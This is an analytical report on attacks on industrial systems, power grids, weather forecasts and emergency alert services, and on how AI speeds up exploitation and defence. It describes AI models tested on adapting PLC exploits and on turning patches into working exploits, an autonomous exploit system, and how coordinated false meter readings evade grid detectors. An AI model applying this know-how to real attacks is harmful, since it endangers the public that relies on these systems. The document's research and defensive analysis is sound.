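The public evidence does not show AI use in the US water attacks either. The idea that attackers used AI comes mainly from the Siemens advisory, which appeared three weeks after the Minnesota attack and covers a type of device that water utilities use. Sabin reported the two together under a headline about AI "supercharging" attacks on utilities. But the advisory does not attribute the water disruptions to the AI-written scripts, and changing the password on an unprotected PLC does not require AI. Unit 42 found ordinary engineering software on the Iran-linked group's servers. The group may have used AI for research or programming, as many attackers do, but this is a guess.

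An attacker is known to have used AI in a less successful attack on a Mexican water utility. The same attacker who stole data from Mexican government agencies used AI models to target the utility's industrial systems, according to TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks*. The attempts to guess passwords failed, and Dragos found no evidence that those systems were breached. Dragos presents the case as a real example of attackers using AI to speed up industrial attacks. The case shows that a model can lead an intruder from office computers towards machinery, but it provides no evidence about what the model could have done after getting in.

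### Tests of AI models on industrial devices

In research published in September 2026, the security company Forescout tested the step that failed in Mexico, taking over a controller. Its researchers gave Anthropic's Claude a working attack on one PLC made by the German company WAGO and asked it to adapt the attack to a similar model. The attack used a flaw Forescout had found years earlier and needed no password. Claude had the second PLC's built-in software, analysis tools and a real device to test on. It did not have the source code or a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing while it runs.

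Claude Sonnet 4.6 crashed the second PLC, which proved that the flaw was there. Getting the PLC to run the attacker's code was much harder, because it erased the code before it could run. The researchers switched to the stronger Opus 4.6, told it to ask for help when uncertain, and showed it where in the software to look. Opus then found why the PLC was erasing the code and a way around it. "The AI did not manage to construct the exploit entirely autonomously," Forescout's Daniel dos Santos told Cybersecurity Dive.

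This final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes over several days and cost $535.74 in model usage fees. Once the code ran, Claude took 12 minutes to produce two versions that made the PLC send harmless signals over the network. The researchers then asked it to build a program to control the PLC remotely. One attempt overwrote part of the PLC's permanent memory and destroyed the device.

Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have adapted the attack faster and more cheaply without AI. The fee is not much of an obstacle, since a state could attack 20 related controllers for less than $11,000 at the same price per controller. It would also need an expert for each one, though better models could reduce that need. The test used older models than the best now available, so it probably understates what AI can do today. But it covered only one known flaw on one device, and an attacker who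 can run code on a PLC must still do much more to control a plant. Forescout had earlier used the same flaw in a scenario in which an attacker overrode the safety system of a movable bridge, which took substantial expertise.

Frenos, Proctor's company, tested whether models could plan a whole attack. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reported the results on 21 October. The researchers gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to a specific objective. In nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts at complete plans, the results varied widely:

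| Models | Share of attempts that produced a successful plan |
|---|---|
| Three of the ten | about 90% |
| Three that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign model with downloadable weights | 36.2% |
| Best US model with downloadable weights | 5.2% |

Oddly, models described as frontier did much worse than the best three, and Frenos did not disclose any model names, which might have helped explain the gap. The 36.2% result may matter more than the 90% result, because attackers can run a downloaded model where its developer can't monitor them.

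Frenos gave the models only simple software to guide them, so a better set-up might raise the scores, as might more computing. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on attacks against simulated networks, including a seven-step industrial attack, and found that performance kept rising with the computing used on each attempt.

Models could succeed in the Frenos test by planning an attack, without having to carry it out on equipment that might crash, as Forescout's PLC did, or that might have an undocumented safety switch. A failed attack may still cause trouble, since industrial devices can be sensitive to unexpected commands.

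### The refrigerators in France

A recent attack in France caused physical losses at hundreds of sites without the attackers solving most of these problems. Overnight on Sunday, 11 October 2026, they remotely switched supermarket refrigerators to defrost, and fresh food spoiled. The attack affected about 300 Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 Coopérative U stores, according to *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026).

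Manufacturers include a defrost function in refrigeration units to melt the ice that builds up on the coils. The attackers could use this built-in command without learning how the machinery works. Safety systems are unlikely to block it because it is part of normal operation. The same command also works in every store with the same equipment, whereas damaging 400 different factories would require knowledge of each one.

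The French broadcaster BFMTV reported that the attackers targeted older software on controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss. Intermarché's owner said Danfoss managed the affected systems, but Danfoss had not confirmed that it was the target. Researchers at the security company Claroty had previously shown that an attacker could make a Danfoss controller stop cooling while showing staff normal temperatures. They also counted over 2,700 such controllers that anyone could reach online. It is not known whether the attackers used the flaws Claroty described.

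Nobody has shown that the attackers used AI. The scale of the attack does not suggest it either, since an ordinary script can send one command to hundreds of addresses. No group had claimed responsibility three days later, according to Euronews' *Thousands of supermarket fridges still exposed after cyberattack* (2026).

### False readings that agree with each other

Staff can put a thermometer in the refrigerator to check whether its controller is reporting false temperatures. Power grid operators run a similar check automatically by comparing many meters whose readings overlap. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed how an attacker can defeat this check.

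A control room cannot directly measure everything it needs to know about a grid, so software estimates the grid's state from the meters. In the simplest version, the readings depend on the state like this:

> z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the state and e is the small errors that every meter makes. H is a table of numbers that describes how each reading depends on the state, given the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The software chooses the estimate x̂ that makes the residual as small as possible:

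> residual = ‖z − Hx̂‖

The residual measures how far the actual readings are from those the estimate implies. If a meter is broken or someone has tampered with it, its reading will not fit the others, and a large residual raises an alert.

Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimate by c. The attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, which is exactly how the readings would change if the state really had shifted by c. The software's new estimate is x̂ + c, and the residual stays the same:

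> ‖(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖

In a small example, the state is a single number, 10, and three meters measure it according to H = (1, 1, 2), so without errors they read 10, 10 and 20. The best estimate of the state is the sum of the first reading, the second reading and twice the third, all divided by 6.

| What the attacker adds | Readings | Estimate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10, 10, 20 | 10 | 0 |
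| 1 to the first meter only | 11, 10, 20 | 10.17 | 0.91 |
| 1, 1 and 2 | 11, 11, 22 | 11 | 0 |
| 1, 1 and 1.5 | 11, 11, 21.5 | 10.83 | 0.29 |

Tampering with one meter barely moves the estimate and leaves a large residual, while the coordinated attack moves the estimate by a full unit and leaves no residual. In the last row, the attacker has the wrong figure for the third meter. If the control room tolerates residuals of up to 0.5 because meters are never perfect, this attack also goes undetected.

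The attacker needs to know H, which depends on the grid's layout, the properties of its lines and which switches are open. But the readings can reveal H. Whenever the state in the example changes, the three readings move in the ratio 1:1:2, so an intruder who records them for long enough can work out the pattern with ordinary statistics. Real grids do not follow such simple equations exactly, so a large false shift may still leave a residual.

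The attacker also has to control enough meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter proved that with m meters and n unknown quantities, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always find an attack that leaves the residual unchanged. That means all three meters in the example, or 701 in a grid with 1,000 meters and 300 unknowns. Fewer are often enough in practice, because each meter's reading depends mostly on nearby conditions, so an attacker can make the false readings in one area agree with each other without changing the rest.

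A learned detector can check things that the residual does not reflect, such as whether the readings fit the time of day or the previous hour. In *Machine Learning Methods for Attack Detection in the Smart Grid* (Ozay, Esnaola and colleagues, 2016), trained models detected simulated attacks better than methods based on state estimation. As with fraud models, however, an attacker may be able to evade the detector, in this case while keeping the readings physically plausible. In *ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021), such attacks significantly reduced the performance of models meant to protect a power grid and a water treatment system. Real attacks are also rare, so the models learn mostly from simulated ones and may mistake a storm or a failed power line for an attack.

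Protecting some of the meters gives a firmer guarantee, and in the example one is enough. If the attacker cannot change the first meter's reading and raises the other two by 1 and 2, the residual is 0.91 again. A grid with 300 unknowns would need at least 300 well-chosen meters whose readings nobody can alter on the way to the control room. Protecting that many meters is expensive, but it works even against an attacker who knows H perfectly.

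## False and suppressed public warnings

A false public warning can mislead millions of people at once, and suppressing a real one can leave them in the path of a flood or a missile. Between November 2025 and November 2026, attackers sent false warnings in Ukraine, Russia and Brazil and knocked out a warning service in the United States. Nobody has shown that they used AI in any of these attacks. But forecasters increasingly rely on AI models, which gives attackers a new target at the start of the warning process.

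### From the river gauge to the siren

A flood warning for a river town passes through six steps. A gauge or an observer upstream reports the water level, and a model forecasts the level in the town. An official decides whether to warn people, or a preset threshold triggers the warning. An operator at a console chooses the message and the area. Servers pass the message to mobile networks, broadcasters and apps. Finally, phones ring and sirens sound. At every step, an attacker can cause a false warning or suppress a real one.

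| Step | False warning | Missing warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge or observer | The attacker raises the reading | The attacker lowers or freezes the reading |
| Forecast | Altered data make the model predict a flood | Altered data make the model predict a safe level |
| Decision | A caller posing as a forecaster urges the official to warn | The caller urges the official to wait |
| Console | An intruder sends an alert | An intruder locks the operator out or sends a false all-clear |
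| Distribution | A forged alert enters a feed that other services copy | Ransomware takes the servers offline |
| Phone or siren | A rogue transmitter imitates a real one | The signal is jammed, or people have muted the app |

Attacks on the early steps require more knowledge than attacks from the console, where an intruder needs to know nothing about rivers. Somebody further along may also notice that the data look wrong. If nobody does, every channel carries the same false information, and comparing them will not reveal the error.

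### The attack on Ukraine's Air Alert app

Ukraine's Air Alert app warns people about missiles, drones and other dangers in their region, even if their phones are on silent. The security technology company Ajax Systems developed it in 2022 with government support, and it had 6.6 million active users in January 2026, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps*. Shortly before 11 p.m. on 1 November 2026, the app began sending false warnings of radiation, a chemical attack and street fighting in Kyiv. One message, in Russian, announced the launch of an Oreshnik, a missile that can carry a nuclear warhead. Antoniuk received several of the alerts in Kyiv and found that they looked genuine and used the app's familiar voice.

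*In the Russia-Ukraine war, nothing Is sacred* (Averre, 2026) reports that the monitoring service alerts.in.ua counted 122 false alerts in seven minutes, 103 of them for air raids. Ukraine had recorded more than 7,700 regional air-raid alarms between 1 July and 24 September, or about 90 a day. If the two counts use the same units, the attackers sent more air-raid alerts in seven minutes than Ukraine had averaged in a day.

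Other warning services copied the false alerts automatically, and some outdoor loudspeakers in the Lviv region broadcast the radiation warning. Officials said the national warning system was working normally. That may be true, since the developers describe their own platform as connecting the operator's console and the apps to a system of sirens, but people near the loudspeakers still heard a false warning.

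The false warnings also interrupted real ones. The developers switched off notifications and suspended the app. At 10:54 p.m., alerts.in.ua reported that attackers were flooding its website with traffic. It then spent more than an hour separating real alerts from false ones. Another service, eTryvoga, stopped sending automatic air-raid notifications until 12:15 a.m. Sirens still worked, and officials told people to follow the military's social media channels, but someone asleep who relied only on an app could have missed a real warning.

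Ajax Systems and its partner Stfalcon later said that the intruders had breached an operator's control panel, not the app on users' phones. Key services were back within two hours, according to *Разработчики приложения "Воздушная тревога" дали подробный комментарий о взломе приложения* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал. The developers also denied rumours that the app had leaked users' locations or carried a virus, and said the rumours were meant to make people delete it. Such rumours can suppress warnings without another break-in. If 5% of users had believed them and deleted the app, 330,000 people would have stopped receiving its alerts.

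A previously unknown group calling itself Hitcore Corp claimed responsibility. It said it had flirted with an administrator and persuaded them to download a malicious file onto a work computer. The Russian news site Lenta.ru reported the claim in *Российские хакеры при помощи флирта взломали приложение воздушных тревог на Украине* (2026), citing a Telegram channel. Two days later, the developers said that a control panel had been breached, which fits the group's story. But nobody has independently confirmed the story, and the group may have invented it to embarrass its victims. A language model could have helped with the flirting, but there is no sign of this in either account.

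### The attack on the Russian app

At about 2:45 a.m. Moscow time on 2 November, roughly three hours after the false alerts in Ukraine, the app of Russia's emergency ministry sent users a warning that nuclear warheads were heading for every region. Similar messages appeared in regional emergency channels on Telegram and on MAX, a Russian state-backed messaging app. DC8044, a Kyiv hacking group, claimed to have got in through the ministry app's programming interface and published what it described as technical details. Antoniuk calls the attack retaliation, but Averre cautions that it is uncertain who carried out either attack or whether the two were connected.

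*Hackers hit Ukraine and Russia's emergency apps, send fake nuclear alerts* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes a false message that was full of profanity and called Russia's regions "swamps". It was not written to pass for an official announcement. The ministry confirmed the hack but said that the app was only a supplementary source and that sirens, text messages, television and radio were unaffected.

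Both methods of attack had been used before. In 2023, hackers interrupted several Russian commercial radio stations with false air-raid warnings. The same year, the security company Group-IB reported that the activist group AnonGhost had sent some users of the Israeli app Red Alert a false warning of a nuclear bomb.

### An alien attack on Brazilian phones

Brazil's national alert system reaches more people than an app because it sends messages through the mobile networks and requires no installation. In the early hours of 20 June 2026, phones in Brasília, Rio de Janeiro, São Paulo and other cities sounded at full volume, even those on silent. Antipov (2026) reports in *Телефоны орали даже в беззвучном режиме* that intruders had sent about ten different messages at the highest alert level. One message, which contained spelling mistakes, announced an alien attack.

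Brazil's civil defence service estimated that 30 million people in seven states and the Federal District received the alerts, according to IstoÉ's *Alertas Falsos Defesa Civil* (2026). That is about one Brazilian in seven. Brasil 247's *Falso alerta da Defesa Civil alcançou cerca de 30 milhões de pessoas* (2026) reports that the federal police and the telecoms regulator opened investigations. The early accounts do not explain how the intruders got in.

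Few people probably believed in the aliens, but the authorities switched the system off and planned to restore it only after improving its security. The prank therefore removed a channel for warning people about real disasters. An attacker who wanted to suppress warnings before a storm might find it easier to send an absurd warning that leads the authorities to switch the system off than to disable it directly.

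### The loss of CodeRED

In November 2025 the ransomware gang INC Ransom disabled CodeRED, a commercial service that many US towns, counties and police forces used to send emergency notices by phone, text and email. The gang claimed it broke in on 1 November and encrypted the files on 10 November. Crisis24, the company that ran the service, abandoned the damaged platform and moved its customers to a new one.

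Crisis24 rebuilt the contact lists from a backup dated 31 March, so the lists omitted people who had signed up in the seven months since then. These people had no obvious reason to register again, and might learn of the problem only when a neighbour received a warning and they did not. The gang had also stolen contact details and passwords, which fraudsters could use to send convincing fake alerts.

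Wireless Emergency Alerts, the US government's system for reaching every phone in an area, does not depend on contact lists, so a county could still use it if it had other software for sending the alerts. A county that relied on CodeRED alone had to fall back on social media, local radio or knocking on doors.

Ransomware gangs want money and may not care whether a warning service works. Any criminal who breaks into a supplier can suppress warnings by accident, so suppression is more likely than one would guess from the small number of political attacks on warning services.

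### False observations in weather forecasts

An attacker could also make a warning service issue a false warning without breaking into it, by corrupting the forecast it relies on. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes an attack on GenCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind. GenCast uses the state of the atmosphere now and 12 hours ago to forecast its state 12 hours ahead. It then treats that forecast as the current state and repeats the process, up to 15 days ahead. It is a diffusion model, which means it starts each step from random noise and gradually removes the noise until a plausible weather map remains. Forecasters run it many times and treat the share of runs that contain, say, a hurricane as the probability of one.

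The attack is a form of evasion. Software searches for small changes to the observations that push the forecast towards an event the attacker has chosen. Imgrund and colleagues could make the model predict hurricanes, heat waves and intense rainfall that were not coming by changing less than 0.1% of the measurements. They compare this to tampering with the data from one of the nearly one hundred weather satellites that modern forecasts use. The changes were statistically indistinguishable from the instruments' natural errors.

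Such small changes can have a large effect partly because the atmosphere amplifies small differences. Physical models also amplify them, and meteorologists have long calculated which regions a forecast is most sensitive to. A learned model may also be sensitive to patterns that would not have a large effect in the real atmosphere. Google DeepMind has published GenCast's parameters, so an attacker can study the model privately, although a weather service may run a different version or a different model.

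A weather service does not pass raw measurements straight to a forecasting model. Software first compares each one with what the previous forecast predicted for that place and time, and rejects it if the gap is too large:

> |measured − predicted| > k × √(instrument error² + prediction error²)

If a thermometer is typically wrong by 1°C and the prediction by 1.5°C, and the service sets k to 4, it rejects gaps of more than about 7.2°C. That catches a broken thermometer but lets through a change of 0.5°C. The service could detect a crude attack by averaging the gaps. If an attacker raised 10,000 readings by 0.5°C, the average gap would shift by 0.5°C. If the errors were independent, chance alone would typically shift it by only about 0.02°C. But an attacker who raised half the readings and lowered the other half by the same amount would leave the average unchanged.

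A better check is to run the forecast again without one satellite's data. If a hurricane appears only in the runs that include that satellite, forecasters have good reason to inspect its data. Doing this for a hundred satellites would be slow with a physical model, but a learned model can produce a forecast in minutes. The check would flag some genuine data, since one satellite may have the only good view of a real storm forming over the ocean.

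Forecasters can also compare the learned model's forecasts with those of a physical model. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run both kinds of model since 2025. But if both models receive the same false data, their errors may be related, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that a forecast is right than agreement between models that use different observations.

A false forecast of a hurricane ten days away would probably cause headlines and some wasted preparation, but not an evacuation. Officials order evacuations when a storm is much closer, and by then satellite images would show that there was no storm. For the same reason, an attacker could hide a real hurricane only until it appeared in satellite images. The danger is greater for sudden events such as intense local rain, where an official may have only a few hours to decide and little information besides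 the forecast.

### Flood and earthquake warnings

A river forecast may depend on only a few gauges, so an attacker needs to alter much less data. In an invented example, a model forecasts the level in a town like this, in metres, and the authorities warn people above 5:

> town level = 0.8 × upstream level + 0.02 × rain in millimetres

With the upstream gauge at 6 metres and 30 millimetres of rain, the forecast is 5.4 metres and a warning goes out. If the attacker makes the gauge report 5.4 metres instead of 6, the forecast falls to 4.92 metres, which is below the warning threshold, and no warning goes out. A real model would be more complicated, but when warnings depend on a threshold, a modest error can still prevent one from being issued.

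A second gauge further upstream would help catch this attack, because water that passes it reaches the first gauge some hours later. But an attacker who controls both gauges can make their readings agree, as with the meters on a power grid. A camera pointed at a painted scale on a bridge is a useful check because it does not use the gauge's sensor or software. The camera also needs its own connection, or an attacker who gets into the gauge's network may be able to replace the picture.

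Earthquake warnings leave no time for a person to check camera footage before the alert goes out. Strong shaking travels at about 3.5 kilometres a second, so it takes around 29 seconds to reach a city 100 kilometres away. If sensors and software need eight seconds to recognise the earthquake, people get about 20 seconds to take cover. If an official then took 15 seconds to approve the alert, people would have only about five seconds.

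The software therefore has to check the evidence itself. An earthquake's first, weaker waves travel at roughly 6 kilometres a second, so stations 12, 24 and 36 kilometres from the source should detect them after about two, four and six seconds. A signal that only one station detects is probably a passing lorry, a fault or an attack. Requiring several stations to agree protects against false warnings but delays real ones by a few seconds, and an attacker who disables some stations can delay a real warning further.

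### What false alarms do to trust

One Kyiv resident told Reuters that she had understood almost immediately that the nuclear alert might be false. An official at Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation said the attackers had sent the false alerts to undermine trust in air-raid warnings, but that most people stayed calm and the authorities quickly denied the messages, according to 24 Канал's *Злам застосунку "Повітряна тривога"* (2026).

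People who can dismiss a false nuclear warning in seconds might also dismiss a real one, so their calm is not entirely reassuring. This message was also easy to recognize as a hack because it was in Russian, and Ukrainian officials have to use Ukrainian. A language model could have written it in faultless official Ukrainian, and a copy of a routine air-raid alert would have raised even less suspicion.

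Studies of false alarms issued by mistake give mixed evidence about whether people stop responding to later warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. After allowing for other differences, tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, which is a typical difference between places, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. The study measured casualties, not behaviour, so it does not show directly that people had ignored the warnings.

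*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) reports a survey in which people in counties with more false tornado alarms were less likely to protect themselves when a warning came. Their estimates of how often warnings were false had little relation to the actual rate. By contrast, *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether South Carolina residents evacuated for a hurricane.

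The difference may be that residents can follow a hurricane on television for days and decide for themselves, whereas with a tornado warning they have to act within minutes on somebody else's word. The same is true of air-raid alerts. A hack may also do a different kind of damage from a forecaster's mistake. People who know that a forecaster was wrong can still believe that the next warning comes from the forecaster, but after a hack they may want to check who sent it, and a delay of even a few minutes can leave them too little time to take shelter.

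### How to authenticate and cancel a warning

A digital signature lets a receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. The sender's software computes the signature from the message and a secret key, and the receiver's software checks it with a matching public key. The US federal alert system uses digital certificates to check that an alert comes from an authorised agency before passing it on.

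That protection may not cover the final broadcast from mast to phone. Lee and colleagues (2019) showed in *This is Your President Speaking* that 4G phones would display emergency alerts from a fake mobile mast, because the phones had no way to verify them. They calculated that four portable one-watt transmitters could reach almost all of a 50,000-seat stadium with a 90% success rate. A false warning there could cause a deadly crush. Phones could reject such messages by checking digital signatures, but manufacturers and networks in many countries would have to agree on whose keys to trust.

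If the intruders worked through a genuine control panel, signatures would not have stopped the attack on Air Alert, because the system would have signed their messages like any others. A safeguard against a hijacked console is to require a second person to approve each message from a separate computer, with separate login details. If both operators use the same computer, one malicious file can compromise both approvals.

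Hawaii adopted a two-person rule after a false missile alert in January 2018. An employee had mistaken a drill for a real attack, and the software let one person warn the whole state. But waiting for a second person's approval takes time that Ukraine often does not have. The air force's spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, said ballistic missiles arrive so fast that it is already hard to warn people through the Air Alert app, according to 24 Канал's *Чи вплинув злам застосунку "Повітряна тривога" на роботу військових* (2026).

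A compromise is to let one operator send common, urgent alerts but require two for rare ones, such as nuclear or chemical warnings. On 1 November, that rule would have stopped at most the 19 false alerts that were not for air raids, and the 103 false air-raid alerts would still have gone out. A limit on the number of alerts would not reliably stop those either, because a large real attack can also set off alarms across the country within minutes.

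Separate channels let people check a suspicious warning and still receive warnings when one channel fails. After the hack, Ukraine's digital ministry urged people to turn on the emergency alerts built into their phones. But the channels need different sources. If one copies another, they fail together, and a false alert that appears on both looks confirmed. Services that copy Air Alert could reduce this risk by holding unusual alerts until a second source confirms them.

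Officials can also limit the harm by cancelling a false warning quickly. In Ukraine, all-clear messages followed shortly after the false alerts. In Hawaii, officials took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones, partly because nobody had prepared one in advance. A prepared message and permission to send it at once would save most of that time.

However, an attacker who can send a cancellation can also call people out of their shelters during a real raid. A false all-clear is probably the most dangerous message an intruder could send, because people want to believe it. Cancellations therefore need signatures and a second approver as well. An extra minute for approval keeps people in an unneeded shelter for a minute longer, which is much less harmful than delaying a real warning by a minute.

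## Whether defenders can move as fast as attackers

Several of the attackers who broke into banks and government agencies used software flaws that were already public. Once a flaw is public, attackers try to build an exploit (a working attack that uses the flaw) before defenders install the patch that fixes it. AI can help both sides, but so far it has sped up finding and exploiting flaws much more than installing patches.

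### The exposure window

The time to exploit runs from the moment a flaw becomes public to its first use in an attack. The time to patch runs from the same moment until a particular organisation has installed the fix. The difference is the organisation's exposure window:

> exposure window = time to patch − time to exploit

If attackers are ready after 9 hours and a company patches after 14 days, or 336 hours, the company is exposed for 327 hours.

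| Time to exploit | Time to patch | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 14 days | none, because the patch comes first |
| 9 hours | 14 days | 327 hours |
| 9 hours | 3 days | 63 hours |
| 9 hours | 43 days | 1,023 hours |

The case in the first row used to be common. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 known flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit, so a company that patched within two weeks was safe from most of them. When an attacker needs only nine hours, the time a company is exposed depends almost entirely on how fast it patches. Delaying the attacker by another nine hours shortens that time by nine hours, while patching in three days instead of 14 shortens it by 264 hours.

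In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), Hido Cohen of the security company Dream says his team saw an attacker build an exploit for a critical flaw within nine hours of its disclosure and aim it at government customers. The article doesn't name the flaw or the customers, and it doesn't show that the attacker used AI or got in. But the speed is believable, because DigitalToday reports that attackers used a flaw in the programming tool Marimo 9 hours and 41 minutes after its disclosure.

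Few companies patch that quickly. The median time companies took to patch critical flaws rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025 (the last row), according to Verizon figures that Axios quotes.

### Whether attackers are getting faster

The security company VulnCheck keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that, of the 884 flaws first exploited in 2025, 28.96% were attacked on or before the day they were published. The widely quoted claim that attackers exploit nearly 30% of flaws before anyone can patch them comes from this figure.

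The data do not fully support the claim. They date a flaw's publication from the day its entry appeared in the public CVE catalogue, but some flaws were already known from other announcements, as Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine. The 884 flaws are also only those that attackers used, a small fraction of all published flaws.

The share had risen from 23.6% in 2024 but fell back to 23.43% in the first half of 2026 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). This was about 116 flaws in six months, compared with an average of 128 per half-year in 2025. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. But the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200, so the drop in the median probably comes mostly from flaws that attackers took longer to use.

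IT Brief New Zealand reports a far more alarming figure from another project, Zero Day Clock, whose mean time to exploit fell from 21.5 days in 2025 to minus 8 hours in July 2026. The mean can be negative even if attackers exploit most flaws after disclosure. For example, if they first exploited one flaw a year before its disclosure and each of 12 others 30 days after, the mean would be about minus 9 hours.

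Attackers may have sped up since June, when VulnCheck's figures end. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded in September that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. In August 2026, Google counted 22 zero-day exploits, which use a flaw before a fix is available. Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) puts the monthly average for 2025 at 8. One month does not establish a trend, and the count does not show how many of those attackers used AI.

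### How a model turns a patch into an attack

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Suppose a program has room for a name of 100 characters but never checks the length, and the patch adds a check. Anyone who compares the two versions can see the new check and work out that a longer name will overrun the space in the old one.

An AI agent makes this comparison, guesses what the patch was meant to prevent and writes an input to test the guess. It runs the old program, reads the result and tries again until the program crashes. It then has to turn the crash into control of the program, which is harder. To find an unreported flaw, an agent repeats much the same cycle without a patch to guide it. It reads the code for places where the program relies on something it hasn't checked, then tests them.

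Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured how well the company's models can use a patch to work out how to exploit the flaw it fixes. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release to the public because of the model's hacking ability, performed best.

| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws the model could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Time to first crash | about 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
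| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |

The Windows exploits cost an average of about $2,000 each in model usage fees, and the slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Opus 4.8, which Anthropic did sell to the public, triggered nearly as many flaws but produced only two working exploits for Firefox and none for Windows. (The researchers had switched off its safeguards.)

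Firefox users can be exposed even if they update immediately. Mozilla develops the browser in public, and the fixes in the test appeared in its code a median of 19 days before Mozilla released the version that contained them. Mythos Preview built its first exploit in just under an hour. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from monthly to roughly weekly.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, with "no specialized expertise". That probably overstates how easy it is. The researchers gave the models prepared comparisons of the software before and after each patch, and a test machine that reported each crash. The Firefox attacks worked against one component running by itself, not the full browser. The Windows flaws help only an intruder who can already run programs on the machine, though they could give that intruder full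 control of it.

### The first system to do this unaided

In September, Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. In November, it reported one, called exploit_agent, after finding an exposed server that belonged to the system's operator. The software continually compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, identifies the likely flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it, with no person involved (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*).

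The server held the software and its connections to several commercial and locally run models, which establishes that the operator used AI. It also held data stolen from victims. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in the settings were in Russian, which is weak evidence of the operator's identity.

The system's results are less clear. The same server held tools for guessing passwords, so the stolen data may not have come from the system's automatic exploits. A note in the settings described the system as a "pilot". Markovic also reports that defenders face large numbers of AI-written exploits that don't work. Google has shown that attackers can automate the whole process, but not how often it succeeds.

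Flaws in the print management software PaperCut offer some evidence of how quickly and widely attackers can exploit a weakness. Attackers were already exploiting two flaws when they were made public in late August. Within a day, researchers had used language models to write working exploits. A campaign that began four days after disclosure hit hundreds of organisations, and at one of them the intruders took control of the main administrator accounts within minutes. Riley reports that the attackers are believed to have used language models to build their exploits, but this is an inference.

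### Using the same ability in defence

A software company can run the same search on its own code before attackers do, and then ask the model to write the fix. The system tests whether the old attack still works and whether the program still does its job. The second test matters because deleting the faulty feature would also stop the attack.

The US defence research agency DARPA tested such systems in its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that ended in August 2025. In the final, the teams' automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software, and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Each task cost about $152 on average. The organisers had built tests for checking the fixes, which real projects often lack. Google uses similar agents on real software, Big Sleep to find flaws and CodeMender to fix them.

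Models have improved greatly since that competition. In a test on an older version of Firefox, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Claude Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

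Anthropic gave defenders a head start in April 2026 by launching Project Glasswing, which let about 50 organisations use Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 by early June, when Anthropic widened the programme. In October, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) put the number of verified flaws at 129,000 or more. The two totals may not be comparable, because Epoch AI says the first covers only flaws of high or critical severity. Mythos 5.2, released in November, is even better at finding flaws, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

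### Flaws found and flaws fixed

A finding protects nobody until somebody has confirmed it, written a fix and released it. Anthropic keeps a public record of the flaws it finds in open-source software, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) summarises its state in early November:

| Anthropic's open-source findings | Number |
|---|---|
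| Total | 37,966 |
| Made public | 7,349 |
| Marked as duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Only 0.6% of the findings are marked as fixed. Since the start of September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings, about 190 a day, and recorded 15 fixes, about one every four days.

Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and mistaken reports of flaws take up their time. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are genuine. Yet the maintainers of curl, a tool that many programs use to transfer data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanner. One project is a small sample, but anyone who reports flaws by the thousand should probably also supply tested fixes.

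*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports the 217 fixes as the result of the whole project. This is too harsh, because the record leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*).

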